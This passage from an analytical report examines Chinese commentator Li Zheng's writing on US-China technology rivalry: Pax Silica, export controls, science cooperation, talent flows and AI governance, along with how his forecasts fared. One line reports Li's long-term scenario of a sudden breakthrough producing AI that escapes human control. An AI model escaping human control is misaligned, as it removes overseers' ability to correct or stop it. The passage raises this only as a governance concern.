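The Pax Silica Declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), mentions neither China nor export controls. The signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", improve investment security and respond to overcapacity and dumping. They also support cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies. This is the closest the text comes to Li's idea of shared controls, but it leaves each government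 to set its own rules.

Li is right that the initiative is broad. The Declaration covers minerals, energy, manufacturing, chips, networks, software and AI models. But it does not mention technical standards or supply-chain transparency, which Li includes among Pax Silica's tools. On those two points, Li is interpreting where the initiative is heading.

The State Department describes Pax Silica as "a positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted by The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Li treats this language as packaging and says that China is clearly the main target, even though Washington does not name it. Many Western analysts would agree about the target. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as building a coalition to compete with China on AI supply chains. But such competition need not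 mean cutting China off, and the Declaration does not require members to stop trading with Chinese companies.

### Who has joined?

Seven countries signed the Declaration when Pax Silica began in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. They included the European Union, for which the European Commission signed in June. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The totals probably differ because Taiwan endorsed the initiative through a separate joint statement with the United States in January.

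Li argues that Washington chose the members carefully, starting with trusted countries whose industries complemented one another, then approaching India and Taiwan for more manufacturing capacity and engineers. An academic at the National University of Singapore gave a similar explanation to Fortune (2025), saying that a small founding group would make it easier to coordinate on sensitive issues.

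US-based critics thought the partners were chosen less deliberately. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* calls the choice "a bit haphazard", and Bean notes complaints about the absence of Canada and Mexico. Li's view and the critics' view are both plausible for the first few months. The later expansion fits Li's account less well, because such a large and varied membership looks more like open recruitment than a search for particular skills.

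A smaller group did form in November 2026, when the United States, India and eight other members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration provides for five working groups on strategic technologies and critical infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. This partly supports Li's picture of inner and outer circles. But India belongs to this group and not to Chip 4, so willingness to coordinate on security may matter more for membership than an existing role in chip manufacturing.

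Li's prediction about industrial parks has also begun to come true. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* reports that in April 2026 the State Department announced Pax Silica's first infrastructure project, a 16.2-square-kilometre economic security zone in the Philippines. Because the zone belongs to Pax Silica rather than a global Stargate, the middle and outer layers may not be as separate as Li suggests. Maxwell's (2026) *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against the plan. Li says that the outer layer would deliver results at "engineering speed" but does not consider local opposition.

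### Li Zheng on de-risking

None of the three commentaries uses the term "de-risking" (去风险). The first two were published before diplomats began using it widely in 2023. The 2026 essay comes closest when it discusses "removing coercive dependencies" (去强制依赖), a phrase based on the State Department's description of Pax Silica.

These texts do not establish Li's view of de-risking, though Li may have discussed it elsewhere. However, the 2026 essay suggests Li would see little difference between de-risking and strategic competition in this case, because Li treats the effort to reduce dependence on a single supplier as aimed mainly at China.

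### Can the alliance hold together?

Four years before Pax Silica, Yin and Liu argued that a small club of ten or twelve advanced democracies could agree on strict controls more easily, but would exclude countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya, where much of the future digital competition would take place. They expected a larger alliance to be more representative but to struggle to agree on priorities. Pax Silica has faced a similar trade-off, since only ten of its members signed the more security-focused declaration in November.

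They also expected partners to demand economic benefits, beyond shared democratic values, in return for giving up cheaper Chinese products or access to the Chinese market. The Pax Silica Declaration promises investment, infrastructure and access to technology, and does not mention democracy or human rights. In the terms of Li's 2022 essay, it keeps the "real" side of the alliance and drops the "virtual" one. That makes it easier for countries with different political systems to join, but gives members less reason to stay if the benefits do not arrive.

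Yin and Liu also doubted whether American commitments would survive a change of president. Trump's second administration created Pax Silica, so Washington's interest in technology alliances has continued, although their form has changed.

Shen and Mo identify five contradictions in Biden's strategy:

- The results fell short of what Washington expected, because China continued to advance.
- American resources did not match the government's aims. Telecommunications providers requested about $5.6 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, for example, against a budget of $1.9 billion.
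- Domestic disputes delayed investment. In June 2022 the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to withhold support from a major technology bill over an unrelated Democratic spending plan.
- Restrictions threatened the sales in China that helped American companies pay for new research.
- Allies had interests of their own. The Dutch government was resisting US pressure to stop sales of older lithography machines, and South Korea's chip industry depended heavily on Chinese customers.

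The last contradiction proved less of an obstacle than it appeared in 2022. The Netherlands introduced new limits on lithography machines in 2023, so an ally's commercial interests could delay cooperation without preventing it. Shen and Mo thought that, despite the contradictions, Washington would seriously restrict China's leading technology companies abroad, though it would fail to contain China's rise.

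Li writes much less about such obstacles in the 2026 essay. Li describes an AI industry whose pace and costs the United States could fully control, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Pax Silica is a voluntary initiative of about 25 governments. Liu Weidong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another participant in the Huanqiu discussion, expects the American effort to fail or backfire because it goes against market principles and the interests of US companies. Li made a similar argument about decoupling in 2020 but does not repeat it for Pax Silica.

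## What should China do, and have Li Zheng's forecasts held up?

Li Zheng writes far more about American policy than about what China should do. Li usually gives advice near the end of a commentary, and sets goals more often than proposing programmes. The advice has changed with Li's view of the threat. In 2021 Li expected Washington to spend much more on research, and focused the advice on conditions inside China. By 2026 Li saw the United States organising supply chains with partners, and wanted China to do more abroad.

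### Attract talent

In the July 2021 article, Li warned that rising American research budgets would have a "siphoning effect" (虹吸效应) on the world's scientists and research projects. Li thought open competition for people, projects and markets might be harder on China than Trump's decoupling, which had mainly created uncertainty about which side other countries would choose. Li therefore argued that China would have to improve its ability to attract talent and its environment for innovation, but did not say whether that meant higher salaries, easier visas or different research funding.

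*As Trump visits China, Beijing is reshaping the global technology race*, an essay on the Australian opinion site Pearls and Irritations, suggests that funding and incentives matter most. China's five-year plan for 2026–30 gives basic science a larger role than the previous plan did, but the Chinese research system has historically rewarded speed and volume over patient, risky work. If the essay is right, recruiting more scientists will not be enough.

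### Keep the science agreement alive

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed the China-US Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979, and the two governments renewed it about every five years. In August 2023 they extended it for only six months. According to the author-page summary of Li's October 2023 essay, Li thought the agreement was still important because it had always been the quickest to recover after friction. Li wanted both sides to work hard to extend it beyond American election cycles.

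Li was less hopeful by July 2024. In *The Future of China-U.S. Sci-Tech Cooperation* (2024), Li expected the agreement to protect joint research less and less. To avoid a complete break, Li proposed that the two countries protect student exchanges and basic research, which still greatly benefit both, and work together on clean energy and vaccines. Li also proposed that they define more clearly which technologies affect national security and hold regular talks to share information about sensitive ones.

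Li's proposal on national security resembles "small yard, high fence" more than Li's criticism of that policy suggests. Both depend on a clear boundary around sensitive technology, but Li wants the two governments to work it out together. Li's reason is the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look threatening to another, which responds with its own. More openness about each side's intentions could reduce such misjudgements, although Li does not explain why either military would agree to it.

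The agreement did survive, but in a narrower form. China's State Council (2024) announced in December 2024 that the two governments had extended it for five years from 27 August 2024, past the end of Trump's second term. Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, reports that the new version covers fields such as climate, oceanography, geology and influenza data, and excludes AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. It also applies only to work between governments, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. Beijing had always seen the old agreement as support for cooperation between universities and other non-governmental bodies too, so this change may matter more to China.

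Li was therefore right that the agreement would offer less protection. According to the Quincy Institute, many Chinese researchers now think that working with Americans could damage their careers, and some research groups choose to avoid it. Li does not mention this obstacle. The American visa restrictions and "judicial harassment" that Li blames contributed to this caution, but Washington could not remove it alone.

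### Govern the risks of AI together

In 2020, Li recommended international governance of technology as a way to avoid the costs of decoupling. After ChatGPT appeared, Li applied the idea to AI. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (2023) mostly states the Chinese government's position, which Li summarises in four principles: AI should serve people, fit national development strategies, develop under strict regulation and benefit all humankind. Li calls for common rules and a global governance system because "vicious competition" could lead to dangerous abuses.

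Li gives a fuller argument in *Navigating the Complex World of AI* (2024), which considers three periods:

- In the near term, governments care more about the benefits of AI than its risks, so they will resist binding rules. Other countries will put little pressure on China and the United States to cooperate.
- In the medium term, open-source development will spread AI widely. Individual scientists working across borders will influence it more than governments or companies do, which makes risks harder to trace.
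- In the long term, a sudden breakthrough could produce AI that escapes human control, before any regulator expects it.

Li concludes that the two governments should focus on the most serious risks and encourage talks between scientists and think tanks. Export controls "simply cannot eliminate strategic risks", and a divided technological system might leave some AI development unsupervised.

This is a reasonable objection to relying on controls alone. But the American controls were meant to limit China's military and technological progress, and they could do that without making AI safe. A supporter could also argue that developers would be easier to supervise if fewer of them had very large amounts of computing power. Li's point about open-source development is a partial answer, since capable models spread whether or not the hardware does.

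### Avoid being "choked" or "priced"

Li's most distinctive advice, in a February 2026 commentary on Pax Silica, is that China must avoid being either "choked" (被卡住) or "priced" (被定价). A country is choked when another country withholds something it needs, and priced when it must compete at higher cost inside rules and technology systems that others control. Li believes Washington wants to build technical standards, data security and supply-chain resilience into the final price of AI.

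Li says that China still needs breakthroughs in single technologies, but that it is more important to expand international cooperation, gain influence over standards and governance, and find partners abroad at every stage of the supply chain. This is because a Chinese company that makes all its own chips, and so cannot be cut off by a foreign government, may still have to redesign its product and pay for inspections to sell in a country that has adopted American security standards.

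Li names no standard that has already raised Chinese companies' costs and no country that China should approach first. Li also doesn't say what partners would want from China. Governments worried about depending on one supplier may not feel safer if that supplier is Chinese.

### How do other Chinese proposals compare?

Two Chinese economists, Gu Xueming and Liu Yiming, are more specific in an article published in the journal 国际贸易 (Intertrade) in November 2022. CSIS published it with an English translation as *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*. They divide "technology power" into technical advantage, influence over rules and standards, and the ability to make a country's actions seem legitimate. Technical advantage is the foundation of the other two.

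Gu and Liu therefore see breakthroughs in choke-point technologies as the basis for cooperating with other countries as equals. They want the state to organise companies and research institutes around major projects, as it did for the BeiDou-1 satellite navigation system. Li's 2026 essay gives partnerships priority over breakthroughs. The two approaches are compatible, but they would lead to different spending.

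Gu and Liu also suggest that China work with American allies, cooperating with Europe on the digital and green economies and with Japan and South Korea on a supply-chain initiative that includes South-East Asia. They say developing countries could form an "anti-intervention alliance" against economic and technological sanctions. They warn against making concessions to Washington merely to obtain cooperation, and think China may have to accept serious political damage to show its resolve.

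Unlike Li, they propose negotiating with the United States over which industrial subsidies are acceptable. This at least addresses a common foreign complaint. In *美国对华经贸脱钩与去风险* (2025), Zhao Chunlei and Liu Zilin make the usual recommendations on research and openness, but also recommend expanding the domestic market so that Chinese companies depend less on foreign buyers. Li's advice includes little about domestic demand.

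### Did an American research surge draw away talent?

Li made three forecasts in the July 2021 article. One, that American research spending would surge and attract the world's scientists, has largely failed. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, did provide $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry over five years. But Gu and Liu note that it was a compromise, reached after disputes among Democrats had repeatedly stalled the Endless Frontier Act, the research bill Li had cited.

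Li's later writing contradicts the 2021 forecast. *How Trump Is Draining America's Scientific Vitality* (2025) describes frozen funds for climate monitoring, large cuts to programmes at the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and restrictions on foreign students. Li now expects a long-term brain drain from the United States and suggests that China may attract some of the scientists who leave. The essay does not mention the earlier forecast.

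Li's main figure, which Li attributes to the journal Nature, is that 75% of US scientists were thinking of leaving the country. It came from a poll of readers who chose to respond, so it probably overstates the share among all scientists. Many people who consider emigrating also never do. The essay also wrongly calls Robert F. Kennedy Jr. the director of the National Institutes of Health, when he is the US health secretary.

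The movement of students is better evidence. Zhao and Liu report that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from 373,000 in 2018 to 289,000 in 2022. The number studying engineering fell by almost 30% between 2017 and 2022. The pandemic explains part of the decline. But the Quincy Institute finds that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there, reversing a four-decade pattern. Li correctly saw that talent would matter, but did not foresee that American policy would drive so much of it away.

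The United States also did not widen its lead over China in research spending. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, reports that China was expected to overtake the United States in 2026.

### Has the global technology system split?

In 2021, Li also forecast a rising risk that China and the United States would develop separate technology chains, with few shared ideas, markets or customers. This has happened in some fields.

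Joint US-Chinese scientific papers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute. Over roughly a decade, joint research on advanced neural networks and on wireless communication fell by more than half, while joint research on genetics and epidemiology grew by 78%. American scientists' joint papers with EU researchers increased by 21% between 2017 and 2024, so they did not withdraw from foreign cooperation in general. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post warns that the renewed science agreement could itself reinforce separate scientific blocs.

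The trade figures are less dramatic. According to Zhao and Liu's data, China's high-tech exports to the United States fell by 17% between 2018 and 2023, to about $125 billion, and its high-tech imports fell by 22%, to about $42 billion. Aerospace accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall in imports, and China's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 probably explains much of that. With this much trade remaining, it is hard to describe the two countries as separate systems.

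In AI, the split is clearer in hardware than in models. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Li forecast a growing risk of a split, and in that limited sense the forecast was right.

### Did the United States change lanes?

Li's third forecast was that Washington would stop competing directly in 5G and applied AI and concentrate on less mature fields such as "strong AI" (强人工智能), quantum computing and genetic engineering. Li expected results in these fields to take longer to appear and to make catching up harder.

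This was a good forecast for AI. ChatGPT appeared sixteen months later, and in April 2023 Li acknowledged that China was strong in autonomous driving and machine vision but still at an early stage with large models. American companies had the strongest general-purpose models in December 2026. However, Li had expected public research spending to drive the change, and private companies led the work instead. By November 2025 Li was complaining that Trump preferred applied industrial technology to basic science, nearly the opposite of the 2021 forecast.

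The United States did not give up applied AI either. Zhang Weiwei, a participant in the February 2026 Huanqiu discussion, describes an American plan to make the world depend on US technology, products and standards. Washington screens US investment in Chinese quantum companies, which is evidence of concern about quantum computing but does not establish that it moved research money there from other fields. The evidence for a similar shift to genetic engineering is no stronger.

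### What did Li expect from Trump's second term?

In *What Tech Policy Might Look Like Under Trump 2.0* (2025), published a week before Trump returned to office, Li expected wider export controls, pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more chip-making equipment, and a campaign against Chinese products in foreign markets. Li also thought Trump's pragmatism might bring some relief, as his friendlier attitude to TikTok suggested.

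Both happened. The US government restricted more Nvidia chips in April 2025 and announced the Affiliates Rule in September. On 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping reached a deal in Busan that, according to the Atlantic Council, at least temporarily eased several disputes. Washington then suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from November 2025, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. It also became willing to allow conditional sales of the H200 chip.

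A forecast of tighter controls with some easing would have been hard to disprove, so Li's more specific claims are a better test:

- **Congress:** Li warned that it might pass restrictions it had recently left out of major bills, including limits on technology investment in China. In December 2025 the COINS Act expanded the government's screening of such investment, as Li had feared.
- **Technology executives:** Li hoped that Elon Musk and others would make policy more rational. By July 2025 Li was writing about Musk's public break with Trump.
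- **Engagement:** Li said Trump was not interested in constructive engagement. The Busan deal and Trump's visit to China in 2026 count against this, although neither settled the main disputes over technology.

Li also missed an important reason for the easing. Li had attributed possible concessions mainly to Trump's character and advisers, whereas the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, sees the easing partly as an admission that Chinese pressure works, including Beijing's control over licences for critical raw materials.

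Lael Brainard, a former economic adviser to Biden, describes a broader easing than Li's phrase "some sectors" implies. In *America's Self-Defeating China Strategy* (2025), Brainard argues that Trump abandoned both Biden's policy and the strategic direction of his own first term. Brainard is not a neutral judge, having helped make Biden's policy. But the COINS Act suggests that Congress had not changed direction.

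### Can export controls hold China back?

In the February 2026 discussion, Liu Weidong says American restrictions cannot hold back China's technological progress and have made the country more self-reliant. Li made a narrower claim in 2022, that Trump's measures had not significantly slowed China's progress in semiconductors or AI. Li does not repeat that claim in the 2026 essay, and still treats being "choked" as a danger.

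The claim combines two questions, whether controls slow China and whether they stop it. What they cost the United States is a third question.

The evidence that controls slow China is mostly indirect. According to the Rhodium Group, the Trump administration argues that Biden's chip policy will give Huawei the Chinese market as soon as the company can offer an alternative. That assumes Huawei could not yet fully replace the restricted American chips, so Chinese buyers had to manage with less. Zhang Weiwei says some Chinese companies have still built computing power on a large scale through new system designs, better connections and more efficient scheduling, but gives no figures. Huawei might have trailed American chipmakers even without controls.

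Trade figures offer only weak support. China's imports of American electronics fell by 28% in 2023, the first full year of the broad chip controls, according to Zhao and Liu's data. But the American share of China's electronics imports fell only from 3.7% to 3.2%, so part of the drop came from China importing fewer electronics overall.

Controls have not stopped China. In December 2026, the best Chinese AI models were only months behind the best public American ones, although the leading American laboratories also had stronger unreleased models. Zhang Weiwei says Chinese suppliers provided 45% of the country's semiconductor manufacturing equipment in 2025. That is further evidence that controls can't stop China, but by his figure foreign suppliers still provided more than half of the equipment. The overall percentage is also weak evidence about the most advanced machines, which are the hardest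 to replace.

Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely with more computing power, so the small gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that controls had little effect. But the Rhodium Group describes Biden's policy as meant to keep as wide a lead as possible, and by that standard a gap of months is a partial success at best.

Most estimates of the cost to the United States concern a more extreme policy than any Washington has imposed. Gu and Liu cite the Boston Consulting Group's 2020 estimate that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American semiconductor companies 37% of their revenue and 15,000 to 40,000 jobs. The Trump administration's concern about Huawei points to a more realistic cost, the loss of Chinese customers to a domestic supplier. Any progress Huawei makes would weaken the case that controls can stop China, and would also lose Nvidia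 more Chinese customers.

Lo reports in *Beijing will come out of decoupling worse off than the US* that researchers at Peking University concluded that technological decoupling would hurt China more than the United States. Li could still be right that decoupling damages American innovation, since both countries can lose. But if Washington expects China to lose more, it has less reason to stop decoupling.
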